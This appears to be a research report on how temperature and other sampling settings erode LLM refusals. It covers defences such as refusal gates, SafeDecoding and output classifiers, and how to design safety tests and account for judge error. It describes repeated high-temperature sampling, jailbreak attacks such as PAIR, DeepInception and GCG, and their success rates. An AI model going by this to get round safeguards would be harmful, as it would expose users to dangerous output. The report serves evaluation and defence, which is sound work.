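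A simpler version of the gate that generates the whole greedy response before deciding nearly doubled the median response time on prompts that the models did not refuse. The gate itself added only 2.2% to 4.3%, because the opening of a response usually shows whether it is a refusal. On average, it generated between 1.4 and 3.1 extra tokens on these prompts.

### What the gate changed

Howard and colleagues tested seven models with about 2 to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, roughly half of which a model should refuse. They sampled every prompt with ten seeds at each of the temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal, and the majority vote matched human labels on 45 of 50 responses.

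Refusal preservation is the share of greedy refusals that remain refusals when the response is sampled. At temperature 2, it averaged 91.9% without the gate and 98.3% with it. The lowest figure without the gate, 84.0%, came from the largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, on WildJailbreak prompts. At temperature 1, the same model preserved 94.5% of these refusals.

The gate makes a bigger difference when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly. The table shows the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. The last column shows the share of greedy refusals that the gate missed.

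| Model | No gate, T = 1 | Gate, T = 1 | No gate, T = 2 | Gate, T = 2 | Refusals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 9.6% | 25.1% | 11.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 4.3% | 20.6% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 6.1% | 28.4% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 4.0% | 20.3% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 4.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
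| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 1.5% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Without the gate, every refused prompt has some chance of getting an answer, so the share keeps rising as people draw more samples. With the gate, a recognised refusal comes back the same every time, so the share should level off near the last column, at about 2.5% for Llama and 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, however many times people try. Training can only lower the chance of failure per attempt. The limit is approximate because greedy decoding sometimes produces a different opening when the server's stored results differ. Rewording the prompt also leads to a new decision.

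Most refusals that the gate missed on Qwen2.5-7B deflected the request or argued with it instead of declining outright. A looser gate might catch more of them. Howard and colleagues tried one on Llama-3.1-8B that kept going when the model gave at least 5% probability to continuing a known refusal. At temperature 2, preservation on WildJailbreak rose from 98.5% to 99.3%. But on JailbreakBench, where there were no refusals left to recover, the share of prompts the model handled correctly fell from 89.4% to 84.0%.

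Checking the greedy response for stock refusal openings works better than checking sampled responses, because temperature changes how refusals are worded. For harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with a recognised refusal opening fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. Coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2% of samples, and most of the change was from stock refusals to refusals in other words.

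These figures also depend on truncation. Each model used one fixed truncation rule throughout, which was its default for every model except Llama. In a pilot with Llama's default top-p of 0.9, 99.97% of responses at temperature 2 were degenerate, so its results come from p-less sampling, which kept the text coherent.

### What the gate preserves by mistake

The gate preserves the greedy decision even when that decision is wrong, so it does not stop a disguised request that the model answers under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts under greedy decoding. At temperature 2 with the gate, it refused 75.7%, which leaves about a quarter of the prompts that it did not refuse. The researchers used only the plainly worded prompts in WildJailbreak.

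The gate also makes mistaken refusals permanent. Without it, a user whose harmless request is refused can try again and may get an answer. At temperature 2, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts without the gate and 68.5% with it, the largest drop in the study.

A response can also become harmful without the model losing a refusal. Among prompts that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, between 0.7% and 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful. The gate has no effect on these harmful samples.

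Reasoning models would be harder to gate this way. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the five models that offered it. With reasoning on, the model might have to write a long chain of thought before a greedy probe reached the opening of the reply, which would cancel most of the time saved. Their second version, which may be more suitable, uses a small classifier on the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the greedy response will be a refusal, and generates a probe only when the prediction is uncertain. This version preserved about as many refusals as the first and added at most 0.5% to the median response time, although for six of the seven models that figure excludes the classifier's running time.

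### Changing the probabilities or interrupting the response

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the response itself. It needs a second model, the expert, which is a copy of the original with extra safety training. For tokens that both models rank highly, the software computes

score(x) = P(x) + α · (P_expert(x) − P(x))

where P is the original model's probability for token x and α sets the expert's influence. Suppose a disguised request leaves the original model with a 40% chance of starting to refuse and a 60% chance of starting to comply, while the expert's chances are 95% and 5%. With α = 3, the refusing token scores 2.05 and the complying token −1.05.

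Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Llama-3.1-8B, applying it to the first two tokens and taking the highest-scoring token each time. Temperature therefore affected only the rest of the response. At temperature 2 it preserved between 98.0% and 99.7% of greedy refusals, about as many as the gate. Unlike the gate, it also corrected wrong decisions to comply, but at a high price in harmless requests:

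| | SafeDecoding | Refusal gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 70.9% | 91.9% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts answered | 33.9% | 86.4% |

Part of that price may come from the expert, which was built on Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 because no matching one existed.

Running an expert as large as the original model takes a lot of computation. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a much smaller expert that has learned to refuse even after a response has begun harmfully. The small model also speeds up generation by serving as the draft model in speculative decoding, but unlike an ordinary draft model, it is meant to influence the text.

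But a small model is also worse at everything else. When the researchers used a 1.1-billion-parameter expert in SafeDecoding with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the larger model got worse at school mathematics if the expert's influence was strong and remained unsafe if it was weak. They therefore measure how often the combined system accepts the small model's tokens, for example in groups of seven. Frequent agreement suggests a harmless request, so the software mostly samples from tokens that both models favour, falling back on the large model's choices when its top tokens are missing from that set. If they often disagree, this suggests that the large model is complying where the small one would refuse, and the software adds the small model's top tokens to the candidates. With this method, the large model could recover from harmful openings, stayed helpful on ordinary requests and ran faster.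 For Vicuna, which had weaker safety training, the method protected better than fine-tuning the large model directly.

Any-depth alignment, proposed by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, interrupts the response rather than changing the token probabilities. Chat software places a short header before each of the model's replies. In safety training, refusals come right after this header, so the header itself can trigger a refusal. About every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished response, inserts the header again and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the response and shows the user the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response.

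With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens of a supplied harmful answer, whereas it had usually failed to refuse after 100 tokens without the check. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the inserted header, so the model doesn't have to write extra text. With this version, open models refused nearly 100% of the time after harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens, and the average success rate of several adversarial prompt methods fell from over 50% to below 3%.

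The tests covered supplied openings, adversarial prompts and fine-tuning, so they give only indirect evidence about changed generation settings. But the classifier checks text after it has been generated, and its result for a given text doesn't depend on the temperature used. A higher temperature can still produce more bad starts for it to catch. If the classifier runs every 100 tokens, a user may see up to 100 harmful tokens before the next check, unless the software holds them back.

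### Separate classifiers

Many services run a classifier that is independent of the model's own decision to refuse. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model responds, so generation settings can't affect its result. Howard and colleagues compared their gate with three input classifiers that sent suspicious prompts to greedy decoding. Two of them preserved about as many refusals as the gate, but they also flagged many prompts that the model would have answered, including up to 77% of those in JailbreakBench. A false alarm in this experiment only made responses less varied, but if a service blocks flagged prompts, the user gets no answer.

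An output classifier reads the response, so it has more information than a classifier that reads only the prompt. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a model's activations barely separated harmful conversations from harmless ones right after the prompt, but separated them well at headers inserted later in the response. Output classifiers can also catch a harmful response to a prompt that looked harmless.

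If a model has a 3.1% chance of a harmful response at temperature 2 and an output classifier catches 98% of harmful responses, the chance that one gets through falls to 0.06%. Someone who sends the prompt 1,000 times still has a 46% chance of getting at least one harmful response, if the classifier's misses are independent. The classifier lowers the risk at every temperature, but unlike the gate, it doesn't guarantee the same outcome each time a given prompt is sent.

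Guard models also raise false alarms. In Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2, Llama Guard 4 caught 91% to 95% of harmful answers 500 tokens long, but it also flagged 13.2% of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU and 6.7% of a set of programming tasks.

Large providers already use such classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, classifiers for cyber and biological misuse run while the model is writing. They can pause a response for several seconds or block it, and they sometimes interfere with legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, safety classifiers also run on Claude Fable 5.2, and programmers can have most declined requests retried automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. A safety test of the whole service would have to include those two models.

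### Which settings users can still change

Providers of hosted models have been removing generation settings from newer models, especially those that reason before answering. The table draws on Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, documentation from Moonshot AI (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models), and software developer Vincent Schmalbach's 2026 report on Google's migration guide.

| Model | Temperature and truncation |
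|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Users must leave out temperature and top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Users can set temperature and top-p only with reasoning effort at "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Users must leave out temperature, top-p and top-k |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service accepts all three but ignores them |
| Kimi K2.6 | Temperature and top-p are fixed, with one response per request |

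Anthropic tightened its limits on sampling parameters over about a year. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted either temperature or top-p, but not both, according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 later restricted these parameters, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists the same restrictions for Claude Fable 5. On Amazon's cloud service, Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and it doesn't accept top-k, according to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*.

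Safety may not be the main reason providers discourage changes to generation settings. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0, although users could still change it. The guide warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning.

A service that ignores a setting instead of returning an error can mislead testers. For example, someone who runs Gemini 3.6 Flash at five temperatures gets five sets of responses from the same distribution, and could conclude that its refusals are unusually stable.

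Fewer settings mean fewer combinations to test. In the earlier example of 300 prompts and 20 settings, a test at the default settings covered 5% of the grid. If the provider fixes temperature and truncation, only 300 cells remain and the same test covers them all. Adjustable reasoning effort increases the number again. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels, which makes 1,500 cells, and a test at the default level covers 20% of them. Effort can matter as much as temperature, since it had a large effect on whether gpt-oss-120b refused requests scattered through a long text.

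A lower maximum temperature also reduces what training has to achieve. In the two-token model, the score gap required for safety is proportional to the temperature, so if a provider fixes the temperature at 1, training has to produce only half the gap required at 2.

Fixing the temperature doesn't remove the risk from repeated attempts, because Angell and colleagues found rare harmful responses while sampling only at temperature 1. Moonshot's limit of one response per request slows such attempts, but users can still resend the request. Rate limits help more, as does a gate that returns the same refusal each time.

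### Protection in the weights or around them

These protections work only if whoever runs the model applies them. A provider can apply them to every request, and can update a classifier or a list of refusal openings without retraining the model. Someone who downloads the weights can avoid them all by using ordinary software, which samples at any temperature without a gate. For open-weight models, safety training is the only protection discussed here that comes with the weights, although further fine-tuning can weaken it.

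Serving-time protections can still be useful for open models. A company that runs one at temperature 1.5 to write stories has no reason to remove a gate that adds a few percent to response time. The gate protects the company's users when the model fails by chance to refuse a request, but it doesn't protect against someone who runs the weights to get harmful answers.

The protections depend to different degrees on the model's safety training. Refusal-gated decoding can only return refusals that the model would give under greedy decoding. The version of any-depth alignment that inserts a header and relies on the model to refuse works best on models with good safety training. An independent classifier can catch harmful answers even from a model that never refuses.

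A gate can also hide weak training. Suppose a model starts its response with a refusal 51% of the time and with compliance 49% of the time. A gate that recognises the greedy refusal returns it every time, but anyone who runs the same weights at temperature 1 without the gate will see the model start to comply in about half of attempts. A developer who plans to release the weights therefore needs to test them without the gate, even if its service always uses one.

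## How to test coverage across prompts and settings

A safety test supports conclusions only about the prompts and settings it samples. The provider of a hosted model should test the whole service, with its gates and classifiers switched on, across the settings users can choose. A developer who releases the weights should also test the model alone, over a wider range of settings.

### A test procedure

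A basic test has five steps:

1. List every setting the deployment allows, including reasoning effort, the length limit and the program that runs the model.
2. Choose combinations of settings to test, always including the default.
3. Draw several responses to every prompt under each combination.
4. Have a judge label every response, with a separate label for incoherent text.
5. Report the number of harmful responses for each prompt under each setting, then the averages.

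Some entries on the list may be duplicates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues' 49 settings included some. For example, a top-p of 1.0 removes no tokens, so it is the same as ordinary sampling at temperature 1. A service that accepts a temperature but ignores it also produces duplicates. Counting duplicates separately makes coverage look higher than it is.

The prompts need checking too, because some benchmark prompts don't ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten "political activities" prompts from an earlier study with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A test should also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, since changing the settings can affect needless refusals too.

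Testers should keep every response, along with the model version, numerical precision, system instructions, settings and seeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends keeping these records and a similar set for the judge. Testers can then relabel the responses when a better judge becomes available or the definition of harm changes.

### Choosing combinations of settings

The simplest design is a full grid, which tests every combination. But the number of combinations multiplies with each new setting. Three temperatures, three top-p values and three levels of reasoning effort give 27 combinations.

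A covering array is a smaller set of combinations that still includes every pair of values. For this example, nine combinations are enough. Each cell below gives the effort level to use with that temperature and top-p:

| | Top-p 0.8 | Top-p 0.95 | No top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | Low | Medium | High |
| T = 1 | Medium | High | Low |
| T = 2 | High | Low | Medium |

Every temperature appears once with every top-p value and once with every effort level, and every top-p value appears once with every effort level. A tester could also pick nine of the 27 combinations at random.

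| Design | Combinations | Pairs of values included | Chance of including a given combination of three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 27 | 27 of 27 | 100% |
| Covering array | 9 | 27 of 27 | 33% |
| Random | 9 | 19.5 of 27 on average | 33% |

The covering array also makes comparisons between temperatures fairer, because the average for each temperature includes the same top-p values and effort levels. A random selection might test temperature 2 mostly at high effort.

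Covering every pair of values takes fewer tests than covering every combination, and the difference grows with the number of settings. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) gives a word-processor example in which nine tests cover every pair, compared with 72 possible combinations. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, gives an example with ten on-off settings, in which 12 tests cover every pair, compared with 1,024 possible combinations.

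Software testers use these designs because most faults depend on only a few inputs. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. Testing pairs alone would find fewer. According to the paper, testers usually add other methods, such as random tests.

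Refusals can easily depend on three settings at once. In the earlier two-token example, 5.2% of responses began by complying at temperature 2 with top-p 0.95 if the software applied temperature first, and none did if it truncated first. A design that covers only pairs of settings could miss that combination, so it is worth adding the combinations that look most dangerous. In the table above, temperature 2 without top-p appears only at medium effort, so a tester might add it at low effort.

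Covering arrays also come from software testing, where a faulty combination usually fails on every run. A language model may fail only once in a thousand responses under the same combination, so a covering array reduces the number of combinations to test but not the number of responses needed for each.

Random values are useful for temperature and top-p, which can take any value in a range. If a model complies at temperature 2 but not at 1, testing random temperatures in between can show where it starts to comply. Some combinations can be skipped, since truncation does nothing under greedy decoding and GPT-6 Sol accepts a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none".

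### What each measure hides

With h(x, s) as the harmful-response probability for prompt x under setting s, and s_0 as the default setting, three common measures are

average rate = mean over x and s of h(x, s)

rate in the worst setting = max over s of [mean over x of h(x, s)]

change from the default = mean over x of [h(x, s) − h(x, s_0)]

The fourth is the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in any setting. They can give very different impressions of the same results. In this example, each cell is the number of harmful responses out of 100:

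| | Default | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate over all prompts | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The average rate of 1.8% doesn't show that most of the harm comes from two cells. It also weights every setting equally, so a provider that wants to predict harm in ordinary use should instead weight the settings by how often people use them.

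The default setting has the highest rate of harmful responses, at 2.5%. That figure doesn't capture the risk from prompt 2, which is risky only under setting C. Someone who knew the riskiest setting for each prompt would get a harmful response 4.5% of the time on average.

When a tester measures many settings, the highest measured rate of harmful responses tends to be above the true rate for that setting. If 20 settings all have a true rate of 2% and each gets 300 responses, the worst will typically show about 11 harmful responses, or 3.7%. The tester should sample new responses under the setting that looked worst and report the rate from those.

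Three of the four prompts, or 75%, produced at least one harmful response. This measure treats prompt 3, with two harmful responses in 300, the same as prompt 1, with 14. It also rises with the number of responses, so it means little unless the tester also reports that number.

Settings B and C both look a percentage point safer than the default, but prompt 3 became riskier under B and prompt 2 became riskier under C. Reporting how many prompts became riskier, and by how much, would show these increases.

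Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose similar measures for attacks that disguise harmful requests. They ran the PAIR attack with three templates and one to three rounds of rewording. On Mistral-7B, the best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of prompts, and the average was 39.7%. They measure sensitivity by dividing the gap between these two rates by the best rate, which gives 0.425. With three rounds, at least one template succeeded on 88% of prompts. These configurations change the prompt, but the same measures work for generation settings.

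### How many responses to draw

When none of n responses to a prompt is harmful, the 95% upper bound on p described earlier solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is approximately

p ≤ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate p is at most 0.1% for one combination of prompt and setting takes about 3,000 responses without a failure. With 300 prompts and 20 settings there are 6,000 combinations, so testing all of them takes about 18 million responses.

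Even 18 million wouldn't support a claim about all the cells at once, because an average of up to 300 of the 6,000 bounds could be too low. For 95% confidence in all of them together, the 3 in the formula becomes ln(6,000/0.05), or 11.7, which raises the total to 70 million.

The test is also hard to pass. A cell with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 3,000, and a single one is enough to raise its upper bound above 0.1%.

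Pooling makes the test practical by bounding the average rate over many cells. The rate in a single cell could still be higher, and the last column below gives its 95% upper bound from that cell's responses alone.

| What the test bounds at 0.1% | Responses in total | Possible rate in one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole grid | 3,000 | 100% |
| Average for each setting | 60,000 | 26% |
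| Average for each prompt | 900,000 | 2% |
| Every cell | 18 million | 0.1% |

These bounds hold even if some cells are riskier than others. If a tester draws the same number of responses from each cell, the chance of seeing no harmful response is the product of the (1 − p_i) terms, where p_i is the chance that response i is harmful. This product is at most (1 − p)^n, where p is the average of the p_i, so unequal risks only make the bound more conservative. In the first row, which has fewer responses than cells, the tester has to choose the cells at random.

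The second row is a reasonable starting point for most tests. Ten responses in each cell give a bound for every setting and show where to look more closely. Drawing another 3,000 responses in each of the 100 cells that look riskiest would bring the total to 360,000, or 2% of the full test. These cells should include any with a harmful response in the first round, along with some at high temperatures and with weak truncation. If the tester can see the model's scores, the combined probability of known complying openings can also help identify risky cells, and calculating it requires no sampling.

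The rate of unsafe answers can peak below the highest temperature tested. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports results for an OLMo-3-7B model at a range of temperatures, with top-p 0.9. Between 3.0% and 3.9% of answers were unsafe at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. The rate rose to 8.3% at 1.3, then fell to 5.7% at 1.6, where the text had degenerated and the model no longer fulfilled any requests, as measured by one benchmark, SORRY-Bench. Testing only at 1.6 would have understated the risk at 1.3, and the paper's main experiment, run at 0.6, could not have detected it. The first round of a test should therefore include moderately high temperatures as well as the maximum. It should also include greedy decoding, because some prompts are riskiest when the model always picks the most likely next token.

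When harm is fairly common, detecting a change in its rate between two settings takes fewer responses than ruling out rare harm. A tester needs about 3,800 responses per setting, or 13 for each of 300 prompts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level.

Sampling more responses per prompt can't make up for testing too few prompts. If a tester chooses 300 prompts at random from a larger collection and none of them ever fails, up to 1% of the prompts in the collection could still fail. This is the same 3/n formula, with n now the number of prompts instead of responses.

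### The equal-budget control

Testing each prompt under 50 settings gives the model 50 chances to produce a harmful response, so more prompts can fail even if the settings have no effect. If each response has a 2% chance of being harmful at any setting, one response at the default setting will be harmful for 2% of prompts, while one response at each of 50 settings will include at least one harmful response for 64%. Drawing 50 responses at the default would also give 64%, so a tester needs to compare the results across settings with the same number of responses at the default.

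Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in Huang and colleagues' comparison of their own attack with GCG, which adds an optimised string to the prompt. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and used a scoring model to pick one for the judge. For GCG, they drew one response per prompt. They reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, but a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 responses.

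Settings still mattered when Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per prompt at every setting. For the 13B version of Llama 2, the average rate of harmful responses had barely changed at most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. More prompts had a small chance of failure, and those chances added up over 49 attempts. Using the same number of attempts at every setting therefore separates the effect of settings from the effect of extra attempts, but the two can also reinforce each other.

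The result depends on which setting the tester repeats. For example, a model might fail 10% of the time on prompt A under setting 1 and on prompt B under setting 2, and never otherwise. Fifty responses per prompt under setting 1 will almost certainly expose the failure on A but never the one on B. Twenty-five responses per prompt under each setting have a 93% chance of exposing each failure. Varying the settings works better than repeating either one here because the prompts fail under different settings. If a mix of settings beats the default but not the riskiest single setting with the same number of responses, the tester could have used that one setting throughout.

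Maple and colleagues interpret PAIR's rise from 69% to 88% on Mistral-7B as evidence that different templates work on different prompts. But they don't compare the 88% with three runs of the best template, which might also have done better than one. Three runs would succeed on 97% of prompts if every prompt had the same 69% chance in each run, and on 69% if the same prompts succeeded every time. The measured 88% lies between these figures, so it doesn't show how much the variety of templates contributed.

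Repeated sampling can be a surprisingly strong baseline for comparing attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0 for each of 160 unmodified prompts, and their judge labelled at least one response harmful for 83% of the prompts. The study that supplied the prompts used a different judge and tested 17 attack methods on the same model. The best method reached 88%, and most were below 60%.

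The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on the Vicuna model. DeepInception, which puts the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while a rewriting method succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses each. When both were allowed up to five responses per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%. The change also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

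### Judge error

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses may seem accurate enough. But if a tester draws 100 responses per prompt and counts any prompt with a flagged response, this judge will flag

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

of prompts that never produced anything harmful. This assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely for every prompt. If the judge keeps making the same mistake on a few prompts, it will flag fewer prompts overall, but it will flag those few almost every time.

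False alarms also swamp rare harm in the average rate. If p is the true rate of harmful responses, the expected share that the judge flags is

(share of harmful responses caught) · p + (share of harmless responses flagged) · (1 − p)

If 0.1% of responses are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 1.1% of all responses, and about eleven of every twelve flags will be wrong.

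Checking every flagged response corrects most of the judge's errors. In a test of 60,000 responses, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 600 false flags, which people can read. In a test of 18 million, it produces about 180,000, so a second automated judge would have to screen the flags before people read them. Checking flags can't recover harmful responses that the first judge missed. If that judge misses 20% of them, finding none in n responses gives an upper bound on p of 3/(0.8n), so bounding p at 0.1% takes 3,750 responses instead of 3,000.

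Repeating the judgment reduces random errors. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* describes a judge that labeled the reasoning behind one refusal safe roughly 80% of the time, controversial 10% and unsafe 10%. The researchers took the majority of nine verdicts for each response. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being "unsafe", the chance that five or more of the nine are wrong is only 0.09%. If a tester also counts "controversial" as unsafe, it is 2%. But voting makes consistent errors worse. A judge that misreads a response 60% of the time will get it wrong 73% of the time by majority vote.

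A judge's errors can also change with the setting. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful responses 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same could happen with one model at two temperatures. High temperatures produce more garbled text, and Huang and colleagues filtered out responses made up only of special marker tokens because their judge had flagged them as harmful. A tester should have people label a sample of responses from each temperature and compare the judge's errors across temperatures.

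The repeated-request experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers sent 50 undisguised harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 100 responses to each at temperature 0.8 (the Ollama default), with top-k 40 and top-p 0.9. In the main benchmark, where each request got one response, none of the three judges had found a harmful response from this model.

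| Method of judging | Requests with at least one harmful response in 100 |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with detailed scoring criteria | 50% |
| Manual inspection | about 42% |

The keyword rule counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, so it also counts incoherent text and refusals worded in unusual ways. The Qwen3 judge, which also considers how specific and convincing an answer is, came closest to the manual result. But the manual inspection was informal and relied on one author's subjective judgment, so 42% is a rough estimate. Even so, the model gave harmful answers to a substantial share of the requests after appearing completely safe in the single-response test.

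The gap between judges was even wider for requests translated into less widely spoken languages. Across three models, the keyword rule counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, and the Qwen3 judge counted 2.7%. In 31 of 50 responses, Vicuna merely translated the request back into English. The fine-tuned classifier wasn't always more lenient than the Qwen3 judge. It counted none of the DeepInception attacks as successful, while the Qwen3 judge counted 37.3%.

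### What testers report now

Many safety benchmarks still use greedy decoding and few responses. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, tested 18 models at temperature 0 with top-p 1.0. The paper justifies removing sampling noise by citing Huang and colleagues' finding that settings alone can move open models' safety rates from near zero to over 95%. Removing this noise makes sense for comparing how models respond to different kinds of language, but the same finding suggests that the resulting safety rates may not hold when responses are sampled.

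*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) used temperature 0 for models that allowed it and the provider's default for the rest. This mix of settings will become more common as providers remove the temperature control, and a table of results may compare greedy responses from some models with sampled responses from others.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested 32 open models at their default settings on about 22,000 prompts, with five versions of each prompt and two reasoning modes for ten of the models. The study made 4.6 million calls, almost exactly enough for each model to answer each version of a prompt once in each mode. The researchers therefore seem to have collected nine verdicts on each response but no repeat responses. Repeated verdicts reduce the judge's random errors, but they don't measure how often a model would answer differently on another attempt.

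*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes testing one or a few responses per prompt at a conservative setting as common practice. Its own version of a standard benchmark used three responses per prompt at temperature 0, and several models showed no failures on most prompts. Three harmless responses are weak evidence of safety. Even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a harmful-response probability of up to 63%. At temperature 0, responses to the same prompt are often nearly identical, so the second and third add little information.

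Some testers take more samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 responses for each combination of prompt and temperature, and found harmful responses at every temperature tested. Larsen recommends at least ten responses per prompt for decisions about deployment, but even if all ten are harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is 26%.

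The standard benchmarks specify prompts in more detail than settings. According to *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, HarmBench has 400 prompts and JailbreakBench has 100. Howard and colleagues noted that JailbreakBench prescribes no decoding procedure to keep refusals stable as the temperature changes. HarmBench does standardise one generation setting, the number of tokens in a response. Chouldechova and colleagues report that its creators did this after finding that measured success rates fell as responses got longer, which may partly reflect errors by the judge.

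Developers also report safety results in system cards, which they publish with new models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests slightly worse than other recent Claude models, and longer conversations about as well as Mythos 5. It had reported comparable results for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. How much such comparisons reveal about rare failures depends on the number of responses per request and the reasoning effort. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This warning is about alignment evaluations and uses "settings" to mean situations, but it applies equally to generation settings such as temperature.

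Tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, can involve many more attempts. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's article on the system card for those models, Anthropic made 200 attempts per scenario when testing coding agents. If all 200 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.5%. Testing 300 harmful requests as thoroughly at five levels of reasoning effort would take 300,000 responses.
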